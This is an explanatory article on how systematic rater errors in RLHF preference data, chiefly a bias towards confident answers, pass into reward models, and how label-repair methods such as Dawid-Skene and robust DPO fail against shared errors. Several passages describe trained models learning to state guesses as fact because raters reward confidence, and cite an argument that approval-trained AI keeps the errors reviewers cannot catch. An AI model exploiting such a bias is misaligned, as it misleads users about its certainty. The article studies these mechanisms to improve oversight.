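# Finding systematic errors in human supervision by inspecting what a trained model learned

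## What is a systematic error in human supervision, and when can it be caught?

In machine learning, human supervision means the labels, ratings and comparisons that people provide and developers use to train a model. A language model trained only to continue text from the internet may follow a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers turn it into a chatbot largely by collecting people's judgements of its responses and training it on those.

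The people who supply the judgements (raters, or annotators) make some mistakes at random, such as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. Systematic errors recur in the same direction whenever a response has a certain feature, such as great length or a confident tone. A model trained on the judgements learns this pattern along with whatever the raters got right. Researchers have tried correcting the judgements before training. They have also tried training on the uncorrected judgements, examining what the model learned, and inferring the errors from that.

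### From comparisons to a trained model

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024), a study of how language models express doubt, describes the usual training sequence. Developers start with a base model, pretrained on a large body of text, and fine-tune it on instructions from people. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters see two responses to one prompt and say which they prefer. The two responses and their label make up a preference pair. Nobody can rate every response the model produces during further training, so developers use the pairs to train a reward model to stand in for the raters. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the standard method is to take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal state into a single numerical score.

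A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $A$ and $B$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the score, or reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives $A$ a 73% chance, and a lead of three points 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected}))$ over all the pairs.

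The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has an underlying strength and that raters' choices are a noisy reflection of it. A rater may pick the weaker response, and will do so more often when the two are close in strength. But the formula has no separate term for picking the weaker response because of its tone, so if many raters do that, the scores that best fit their choices will include a bonus for the tone.

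*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the last stage, in which developers train the language model to produce responses that earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Faulty labels still affect it, because it fits the same choices with the same formula. Zhou and colleagues say more generally that biased feedback remains a problem whichever training method developers use.

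### Slips, leanings and disagreements

Suppose raters see the question "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" and two answers. The first says that its writer is not certain but thinks it may be Port Vila, which is correct. The second states that the capital is Luganville. Most raters do not know the capital, and they lean towards the answer that sounds more certain. (The two towns come from an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on when people rely on a chatbot's answers.)

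A rater makes a systematic error when the mistake follows a feature of the answer, such as its tone. A misclick by a rater who knows the answer is a random error, because it is unrelated to the content of the item. Raters who judge by tone will probably do so on unrelated questions too, and other raters will probably make the same mistake, so asking more people does not necessarily help. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, notes that annotators may all agree on a judgement and all be mistaken.

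Honest disagreement is different from error. Raters who know all the facts can still differ over how much detail they want or whether a chatbot should have refused a request. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted the causes of such disagreements by hand and traced many to format, personal taste or views on refusals. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) reserves the word "error" for labels assigned for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or a misreading of the instructions. It reports that over 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. A method that searches for errors by looking for disagreement will therefore find mostly differences of opinion, and it will miss any mistake that the raters share.

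Errors of judgement and differences of taste can both leave a pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, includes demographics and preferences among the sources of variation, and such variation can be quite regular. A regular leaning is therefore not proof of a mistake, and an outside standard is needed to tell whether it is one. Preferring the blunter of two correct answers is a matter of taste and may be reasonable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that people may want caution in a safety-critical setting and dislike it in casual conversation. In the Vanuatu pair, the same preference produces an error, because the question has a factual answer and a rater who checked an atlas would presumably reverse the choice.

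### How far raters lean towards confidence

The example simplifies, but experiments with raters support it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rate. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. This correlation is weaker evidence than the missed errors, because good answers may simply sound more assured, and Hosking and colleagues say they cannot tell which way the causation runs.

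Zhou and colleagues looked for the same bias in four datasets behind an open-source reward model. Raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. They also chose text with emphatic phrases like "I'm sure" less often than plain text, by a similar margin. This preference for plain statements over both kinds is why the wrong answer about Vanuatu is stated plainly. People still take plain statements as confident. In the experiment on reliance, participants who saw only the opening words of an answer relied on a plain opening nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on an emphatic one.

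The reward model trained on those datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings had no answers attached, so accuracy cannot explain the gap. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.9-point difference between plain and hedged openings would predict that a rater picks the plain one more than 99% of the time. That number should be treated with caution, because bare openings are unlike the full responses in the training data, but it implies a far stronger preference than the mild one in the labels.

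Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model in a standard ranking. By its standard, a model that can do the task should score an unhedged correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, both of these above any wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one. All five models scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged one. Adding a hedge to the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer by 22.6% on average. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether the models learned this from labels or, if they did, which labels were responsible.

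### Why the problem grows with the model's knowledge

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats systematic human error as a research problem in its own right. In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, AISI assumes that a model's outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it at a glance. It also assumes that the model is more expert at the task than its human raters and any AI systems that help them. Finally, it assumes that the model is trained on human judgements, which reflect the raters' odd prior beliefs, short attention spans, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

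*AI alignment is a human problem*, an AISI paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgement is biased and shifts with context. They hold different values and disagree about them. They can attend to only a limited amount of material. They are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise. The rater in the Vanuatu example lacks the expertise to check the answer and probably the time to look it up, and so relies on a biased cue. Contested values differ from the other four bottlenecks because, where people truly want different things, there may be no wrong label to correct.

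Raters' lack of expertise is the limit that becomes more serious as models improve. Raters who know the subject have little need to rely on tone, but those who cannot follow the code may have little else to go on. AISI notes that people can often judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. Training on raters' choices would tend to make such a signal unreliable, because it rewards a trustworthy tone whether or not the content justifies it.

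Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), also from AISI, extend this in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* to tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that training for approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. Their argument is about AI systems that do safety research, and they do not measure the effect. The same reasoning applies to the Vanuatu case, where the mistakes left after training would be the fluent ones.

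Giving raters an AI assistant is the natural response, and the early results are mixed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers, most of them bearing on AI oversight. Panels of three unassisted people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions the panels were right and the model was wrong, and on another 22% both were wrong. When the model offered raters three candidate answers, the panels' accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop. If it accounts for much of the drop, this kind of assistant replaces some of the raters' own errors with the model's.

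### Where each approach acts

Repair works on the dataset after labels are collected and before training starts. Some methods use statistical models of how annotators' labels differ from the correct ones. Others search the data for suspicious examples, often using a trusted set, a small number of examples whose labels someone has checked or is willing to assume are correct.

Inspection comes later, and can start from the reward model or the finished language model (under DPO, only from the language model). Zhou and colleagues in effect worked backwards from the language model. Base models produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, and models after RLHF did the reverse. They then tested a reward model, found that it penalized hedging, and found the raters' bias against hedging in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly worked back from the biases of trained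 preference models to their training data.

Inspection can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of those numbers, and hedging appears to be one. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a single property from the activations. Fein and colleagues built a probe for hedging by averaging the activations for hedged answers and for the same answers stated flatly, then taking the difference between the two averages as the direction for hedging. A probe like this requires someone to think of the property first. To find candidates that nobody had in mind, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few features from a long learned list.

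A researcher can look for systematic errors before or after training, and at either stage can examine the labels themselves or a learned representation of the data. Zhou and colleagues took their last step after training, but it consisted of counting hedging phrases in chosen and rejected texts, which anyone could have done before the reward model existed. Conversely, a researcher can run new preference pairs through an existing model, trained on something else, and look for features in its activations that predict the raters' choices before training anything on those choices. At either stage, a learned representation helps to find patterns that nobody thought to count. Waiting until after training provides evidence of which patterns in the labels the model absorbed, but by then it has been trained on all of them.

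## Why does random error average out while systematic error is learned?

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that every rater has a one-in-five chance of clicking the wrong button. These mistakes turn some votes for A into votes for B, and vice versa. Because more raters prefer A, it loses more votes than it gains, and its recorded share falls to 68%, which is still a clear majority.

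To see why this holds in general, let $p$ be the probability that a rater prefers A and $e$ the probability that a slip reverses the label. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and did not slip, or preferred B and did, so A's recorded share is

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. Slips multiply A's lead over an even split by $1-2e$. As long as $e$ is below one half, that factor is positive, so the answer that most raters prefer remains the more likely label. At one half, both answers are equally likely to be chosen, and above it the order reverses.

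The same slips shrink the differences between rewards. When they reduce an 80% share to 68%, the score gap under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Large gaps shrink more than small ones. With $e = 0.2$, a gap of 2 becomes 0.99 and a gap of 4 becomes only 1.32, so no single set of scores can fit every pair exactly, and training produces a compromise. A developer can undo much of the shrinkage by lowering the penalty for drifting from the language model's starting point, because halving every score has the same effect on the model as doubling that penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives a correction for DPO that divides by the same factor $1-2e$, if the slip rate is known.

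Slips increase the number of labels needed to detect a lead. That number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the lead, so a 20% slip rate multiplies it by 2.8 and a 40% rate by 25. In practice, slip rates also vary from item to item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The formula still applies to each item with its own $e$, and the order stays the same wherever that item's $e$ is below one half.

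### A shared leaning becomes part of the reward

Now take raters who never misclick but who all give extra credit for some feature. Let $r$ be the true worth of a response, let $f$ equal 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it does not, and let $b$ be the size of the bonus. The probability that a rater picks A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big([r_A + b f_A] - [r_B + b f_B]\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $r$ replaced by $r + bf$. Training fits the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and with more pairs those scores approach $r + bf$. More data therefore makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bonus $bf$. The choices also don't show whether the bonus comes from a mistake or from taste.

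*ABC-Align* (2026) uses this construction to make biased labels on purpose. In its synthetic experiment, the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. A biased "teacher" (a model that labels in place of people) uses the same weights, shifted in a random direction by an adjustable amount. The larger the shift, the more of the teacher's labels contradict the true reward.

In the Vanuatu example, suppose correctness adds 1 point to an answer's score and a confident tone adds 1.5. The hedged answer that names Port Vila scores 1 and the confident answer that names Luganville scores 1.5, so a rater picks the wrong answer about 62% of the time. When both answers have the same tone, the bonus cancels and the rater picks the correct one 73% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels would therefore look sound on any test that compared answers with the same tone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement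 Learning* suggests fact-checking and expert labels to correct this kind of error.

Under this scoring, the harm arises when a language model does not know the answer. A plain correct answer earns 2.5 points, a plain wrong one 1.5, a hedged correct one 1 and a hedged wrong one 0. A model that knows the capital does best by stating it plainly, which is harmless. A model that does not know it still scores 1.5 points more by stating its guess as fact than by hedging, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

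### Why extra raters help in one case and hurt in the other

Developers can reduce careless errors by collecting several labels for each pair and keeping the majority. If five people judge independently and each has a 30% chance of a random error, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, because three or more must err on the same pair. But if five independent raters all give the same bonus for confidence, the majority is wrong about 72% of the time, compared with about 62% for one such rater.

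| Raters voting | Majority wrong, 30% random error each | Majority wrong, shared bonus for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 62% |
| 5 | 16% | 72% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | over 99% |

Majority voting amplifies whichever answer a single rater is more likely to give. If a developer trains on the majority label from five raters, the wrong answer's lead in the Vanuatu pair grows from 0.5 points to about 0.95. Training on all five labels separately would avoid the amplification but leave the original 0.5-point lead.

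The calculation assumes that raters err independently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a position paper, disputes the common view that inconsistent labels average out at scale. It argues that some inconsistencies depend on the conditions under which people answer, and that aggregating labels may not remove these inconsistencies.

### What learning theory guarantees

In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out the limits of learning yes-or-no rules, rather than preferences, from faulty labels. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller's luggage and report whether the traveller is smuggling. Each report is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. The official wants a high probability of finding a rule that misclassifies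 at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of travellers.

Their strategy is to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest reports. The correct rule disagrees only where a report is wrong, a fraction $\eta$ of the time. A rule that errs on a fraction $d$ of travellers disagrees at the rate

$$\eta + d\,(1-2\eta).$$

Any rule worse than the target therefore disagrees with the reports more often than the correct rule does, by at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$. With a 20% rate of false reports and a 10% target, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of the reports and every unacceptable rule with at least 26%. Enough travellers will reveal that difference for any $\eta$ below one half. The same factor, $1-2\eta$, shrank A's lead, and it reaches zero when $\eta$ is one half. The guarantee is only that the data contain enough information to find an acceptable rule. Angluin and Laird also show that finding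 the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable.

The picture changes if the errors can be chosen to mislead. In the model that Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analyse, each example has a fixed chance of coming from an adversary who knows the correct rule and may supply anything. They prove that no method can reach a target error of $\varepsilon$, whatever the amount of data or computing power, unless the rate of malicious errors is below

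$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The proof constructs two situations that yield identical data. Suppose two rules agree on 90% of cases, and a learner receives 100 honest examples and 10 from an adversary. If rule 1 is correct, 10 of the honest examples favour rule 1 over rule 2, and the adversary supplies 10 that favour rule 2. If rule 2 is correct, 10 of the honest examples favour rule 2, and the adversary's 10 favour rule 1. In both situations the learner sees 90 examples that fit both rules and 10 that favour each, so it can only guess which rule is correct. The adversary needed 10 of the 110 examples, or 9.1%, which is the bound for a target error of 10%.

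This bound does not describe raters directly, because they are not adversaries and cannot choose which items they label. But their systematic errors, like an adversary's, are concentrated where they do damage. Suppose that one pair in ten sets a hedged correct answer against a confident wrong one, and that raters get 62% of those pairs wrong and label everything else perfectly. Only 6.2% of all labels are wrong. Those errors would barely affect a reward model if they were scattered at random, but because they are concentrated in one kind of pair, the model learns to prefer the confident wrong answer in all such pairs. Most audits of a dataset would report the overall error rate, which is the same in both cases.

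### What networks learn first

The theory so far describes a learner that weighs all the evidence, but neural networks can also memorise. A large network will eventually reproduce even randomly assigned labels. Random errors would then do lasting harm if networks didn't usually learn regular patterns first.

In the usual explanation, each training example pushes the network's weights towards reproducing its label. Examples that share a pattern push in the same direction and their effects add up, while randomly wrong labels push in scattered directions and largely cancel. Once the network fits the pattern, the correctly labelled examples exert little further push, so the mislabelled ones dominate and the network memorises them one at a time. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives these two stages mathematically for a two-layer image network.

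Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured how a network learns the true pattern before it memorises wrong labels. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, replaced a share of the labels with random wrong digits, and tracked a small network through 200 passes over the data. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network still gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images after five passes. Memorisation began at around the twelfth pass. By the end, the network reproduced 98% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images had dropped from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%. Stopping training near the peak would have avoided nearly all of that drop.

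Small language models can go through the same phases. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained one from scratch on four-digit addition with 5% of the sums mislabelled. After 4,000 training steps, it answered the mislabelled sums correctly almost every time, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. It began to memorise the wrong answers from about step 5,000.

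Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and found that the networks fitted wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones. They saw the same reversal on MNIST. Most training computes each update from a small random batch, but theirs used the whole dataset, and they suggest that with whole-dataset updates each wrong label affects the network more than each correct one. How well stopping training early works therefore depends partly on the details of the training procedure.

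The early phase doesn't protect against systematic error, because the network learns a regular mistake as it would any other pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes ran a version in which every label was chosen at random from the nine incorrect digits. Their network scored 0.5% on new images, compared with 10% for a network that had learned nothing, because the label was never the true digit and the network learned to avoid it. When they drew labels at random from all ten digits, including the correct one, accuracy was 10.1%, because there was no pattern to learn.

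None of these experiments used preference labels, and all the errors were artificial. If reward models behave similarly, they would learn labelers' shared leaning towards confidence early and keep it. They might even learn it before correctness, since tone is recognizable from a few words, while judging whether Luganville is the capital requires knowing some geography.

### When working conditions shift the raters

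A rater's leaning can be temporary. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace how training would be affected if stressful work changed what raters prefer. They hypothesise that people under sustained strain favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. They say that direct evidence about preference rating is limited, and the evidence for the strain comes mostly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material.

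If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing the more validating response by $\delta$, the overall preference for that response rises by $f\delta$. For example, if a fifth of the labels are affected and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not change this split.

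When raters share working conditions, such as an employer and a schedule, their judgements may rise and fall together, so each additional rater contributes less new information. The standard correction divides the number of raters by $1 + (n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the size of a group and $\rho$ measures how closely its members' judgements are correlated. For groups of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure without changing it, and makes a large dataset look more reliable than it is.

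A move from 50% to 53% gives the validating response a lead of 0.12 points in the reward model. The last stage of training can enlarge that. In the idealised case, a lead of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds that the language model produces the favoured response by

$$\exp(\Delta r / \lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At $\lambda = 1$ the odds rise by 13%. At $\lambda = 0.1$ they more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values for $f$, $\delta$ and $\rho$ to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured them for preference raters. The arithmetic does establish that a leaning too slight to notice in any one rater could become conspicuous in the finished model. They also say what would count against the hypothesis, such as preferences that stay stable over time once an auditor has accounted for changes in topic,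 model version and instructions.

### When an error changes the order of responses

One experiment seems to contradict this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on graded comparisons, in which raters mark how much better one response is on a seven-step scale from −3 to +3, with 0 for a tie. They corrupted the labels either with what they call systematic shift noise, which moved a label one step along the scale, or with random noise, which replaced it with any of the seven values.

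The shifts barely changed the reward model's accuracy. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the model trained on clean labels averaged 84.3%, and the model trained with every label subject to a shift averaged 84.6%. Random replacement lowered the average to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half, and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them.

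The name of the first condition is misleading, though. A coin toss decided whether each label moved up or down, so the shifts had no consistent direction and would not count as systematic error in the sense used so far. They also never reversed a preference, since a label of +1 could become +2 or a tie, but not −1. A random replacement, by contrast, has a three-in-seven chance of landing on the opposite side of the scale, so replacing half the labels reverses about a fifth of the preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues credit the robustness to their method, which learns from the data where one step of the scale ends and the next begins. A simpler explanation is that the upward and downward moves mostly cancelled and left the order of the responses intact.

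The losses under random replacement are also consistent with the derivation for random flips. The derivation shows that the order survives given enough data, but this training set had fewer than 9,000 comparisons. Replacing half the labels at random halves every lead, which quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it.

The experiment does not include a shift in a consistent direction, such as moving every label one step towards the more confident response. That shift would turn ties into slight preferences for the confident response, and slight preferences for the hedged response into ties. By the earlier derivation, a reward model should learn this as a bonus for confidence.

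The harm such a bonus does depends largely on whether it is big enough to change which response wins most comparisons. It is big enough when confidence is worth 1.5 points and correctness 1. If confidence were worth only 0.5, the hedged correct answer would still beat the confident wrong one 62% of the time, and a majority vote would improve the labels. Baygorrea and Gomes found a comparable effect when they mislabelled up to 40% of the images of each digit as the next digit up. Although this error was entirely directional, the true digit remained the most common label for its images. Networks that they stopped training early, using a check that needed no correct labels, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average.

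Preference data is more complicated than digits because the language model goes on to write responses that no rater compared. Suppose raters add 0.1 points for every extra 100 words, and the responses they see never differ by more than 300 words. The bonus is then at most 0.3 points and never outweighs correctness in the dataset. But a language model trained on the resulting scores can write a wrong answer that is 1,100 words longer than the right one, and the 1.1-point bonus would put the wrong answer ahead. The penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages such long answers only to the extent that they were rare in that model.

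## Can a model of the annotators' errors repair labels before training?

Developers who knew how often each rater erred, and in which direction, could correct for those errors before training. They rarely know these rates, but they can try to estimate them from the labels themselves with a statistical model of annotator error. They can then replace the labels with better guesses, or keep the labels and adjust the training objective.

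### Error rates without an answer key

Most later work extends a method from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). The method estimates each observer's error rate from patient records, even when nobody knows the patient's true response.

The method gives every rater a table of error rates, with a row for each correct label and a column for each label the rater might give. Each entry is the probability that the rater gives the column's label when the row's label is correct. For preference pairs, the two labels would be "first response better" and "second response better". Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the model as two random draws. The first draw picks an item's correct label according to how common each label is, and the second picks each rater's label from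 the matching row of their own table. Each rater's label is drawn separately, so once the correct label is fixed, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The method depends heavily on this assumption, which is called conditional independence.

If the correct labels were available, anyone could fill in the tables by counting. If the tables were available, anyone could work out which label is most likely correct for each item. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between the two calculations until the numbers settle. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of items whose correct label is $k$, and $\theta_j(k,l)$ the probability that rater $j$ gives label $l$ when $k$ is correct. One step computes how likely each label is to be the correct one for item $i$, given the labels $y_{ij}$ that the raters gave it:

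$$q_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, y_{ij}).$$

The other step refills the tables by counting, with each item counted in proportion to those probabilities:

$$\theta_j(k,l) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} q_i(k)}{\sum_i q_i(k)}.$$

Suppose five people label many geography pairs, each with one correct answer. One is a geographer who picks the correct answer 95% of the time. The other four are each right 59% of the time, and everyone errs independently. The first pass compares each person's answers with the majority vote. It estimates the geographer's accuracy at about 80% and the others' at about 70%, because the four weaker raters strongly influence that vote. Later passes gradually move the estimates towards 95% and 59%, in a procedure that Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

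The method can do this because of how often the raters agree. Two raters with accuracies $a$ and $b$ who err independently agree on a fraction

$$\tfrac12 + 2\,(a-\tfrac12)(b-\tfrac12)$$

of the pairs. The geographer therefore agrees with each of the others 58.1% of the time, while they agree with one another only 51.6% of the time. Any three raters yield three agreement rates, which are enough to solve for three accuracies. The solution has a mirror image in which everyone is wrong as often as they are right, so the method has to assume that raters generally beat chance. Pullin and colleagues build this into their software as a weak starting belief that a rater is right 60% of the time.

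With these estimates, the geographer's vote outweighs the other four combined. The repaired labels are correct 95% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority vote.

Published gains are usually smaller. *Aggregating MA*, a presentation at the computational-linguistics conference EACL, reports about 93% accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another, three points better than majority voting. The gain is larger when annotators' errors are mostly in one direction. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who missed true examples of a category more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, the Dawid-Skene method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. A rule that gave each annotator a single reliability weight did no better than majority voting,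 because a single weight can't represent the direction of an annotator's errors.

### Four raters with the same leaning

In a variant of this example, every rater's accuracy stays the same and only the source of the errors changes. The correct answer is the more confident one in 60% of the pairs, and the wrong answer is in the other 40%. The geographer is unchanged, but the other four raters now pick the more confident answer 95% of the time, regardless of its content. Each of the four is still right on 59% of pairs and still agrees with the geographer 58.1% of the time, but any two of them agree with each other 90.5% of the time.

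| | Independent errors | Four raters follow tone |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy: geographer / each other rater | 95% / 59% | 95% / 59% |
| Geographer's agreement with another rater | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Agreement between two of the others | 51.6% | 90.5% |
| Estimated accuracy: geographer / each other rater | 95% / 59% | 59% / 95% |
| Repaired labels that are correct | 95% | 60% |

The method has swapped the raters' accuracies exactly. It gives the geographer's vote about an eighth of the weight of anyone else's, and the repaired labels are no better than the majority vote. When the geographer disagrees with all four other raters, the method estimates the chance that the geographer is right at about 1 in 90,000, but the true chance is 93%.

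Checking how well the model fits would not reveal the problem. The method looks for a hidden category that makes the raters' choices independent of one another, and "which answer is more confident" does that perfectly here. Nothing in the labels identifies the category as tone rather than correctness. Adding more pairs or more raters with the same habit would not help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a common cause makes the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. In this example, that share is 40%.

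One response is to drop the independence assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses a model from the physics of interacting magnets, in which one judge's vote can depend on another's. Such a model could treat the four raters as a bloc, but the labels would then fit two explanations equally well. Either the four raters are accurate and the geographer is poor, or the geographer is good and the four follow tone. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves a related result for items that carry several labels at once, which is that three noisy labels are not enough to determine the error rates if they are still dependent after the true label is fixed. Allowing for dependence would at least show that the labels do not determine which explanation is right, instead of producing a confident wrong answer.

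### Correcting the training objective

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The usual approach is then to pool all raters into a single table, the noise-transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an item with correct label $i$ receives label $j$. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gives two ways to use it. Forward correction passes the network's predictions through $T$ before comparing them with the recorded labels, so the network learns to predict the correct label while $T$ accounts for the corruption. Backward correction instead multiplies the losses by the inverse of $T$, which makes the average loss on corrupted labels equal the loss on clean ones. Forward correction worked better in their experiments.

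Patrini and colleagues estimate $T$ from "perfect examples", items whose correct label is certain. If a network trained on the raw labels gives such an item a wrong label with 5% probability, they take 5% as the error rate. They found this estimate to be the method's bottleneck. It has a further weakness for preference data, because items whose correct label is certain tend to be easy. Raters may choose Paris over Lyon as the capital of France 95% of the time, but that doesn't show how often they would choose the right capital for Vanuatu.

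Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, brought the backward correction to preference pairs. Let $L(a,b)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair in which $a$ beat $b$, and let $e$ be the probability that a label is reversed. Their loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - e\,L(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2e}.$$

This works because the loss, averaged over correct and reversed labels, equals the clean loss. With probability $1-e$ the label is right, and the loss for the true order has weight $(1-e)/(1-2e)$. With probability $e$ the label is reversed, and the same term has weight $-e/(1-2e)$. The average weight is $[(1-e)^2 - e^2]/(1-2e)$, which equals 1, and the weights on the loss for the reversed order average to 0.

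Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, using a sentiment classifier to supply the correct preferences. After they reversed 40% of the labels at random, plain DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the robust loss reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. A more conservative variant, which adds the two terms instead of subtracting one from the other, reached only 0.83. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised the final language model's reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

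The correction becomes fragile as $e$ approaches one half. The two terms have weights of 1.33 and −0.33 at $e=0.2$, and 25.5 and −24.5 at $e=0.49$. Training then depends on a small difference between two large quantities, so a small mistake about $e$ matters a great deal. At exactly one half, the formula divides by zero. Suppose the true rate is 0.40, the developer assumes 0.45, and 80% of people really prefer response A. The recorded share for A is 56%, which the correction turns into $(0.56-0.45)/0.1$, or 110%. No set of scores can produce a 110% preference, so the loss keeps falling as the model pushes A's score up without limit.

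A more serious problem for systematic error is that the formula uses one $e$ for every pair. In the earlier dataset, where all the errors fell on the one pair in ten with a confident wrong answer, the overall error rate was 6.2%. Correcting at that rate lowers the correct answer's effective share in those misleading pairs from 38% to 36%, because the correction widens the lead of whichever answer is ahead, even a wrong one. Setting $e$ to 0.62 for those pairs alone would repair them completely, because the denominator would turn negative and reverse the labels. But a developer would already have to know that raters are usually wrong on those pairs, and the guarantees of Chowdhury and colleagues cover only rates below one half. They suggest choosing $e$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels. If the held-out labels lean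 towards the same wrong answers, this test will not penalise that leaning.

### Error rates that depend on the item

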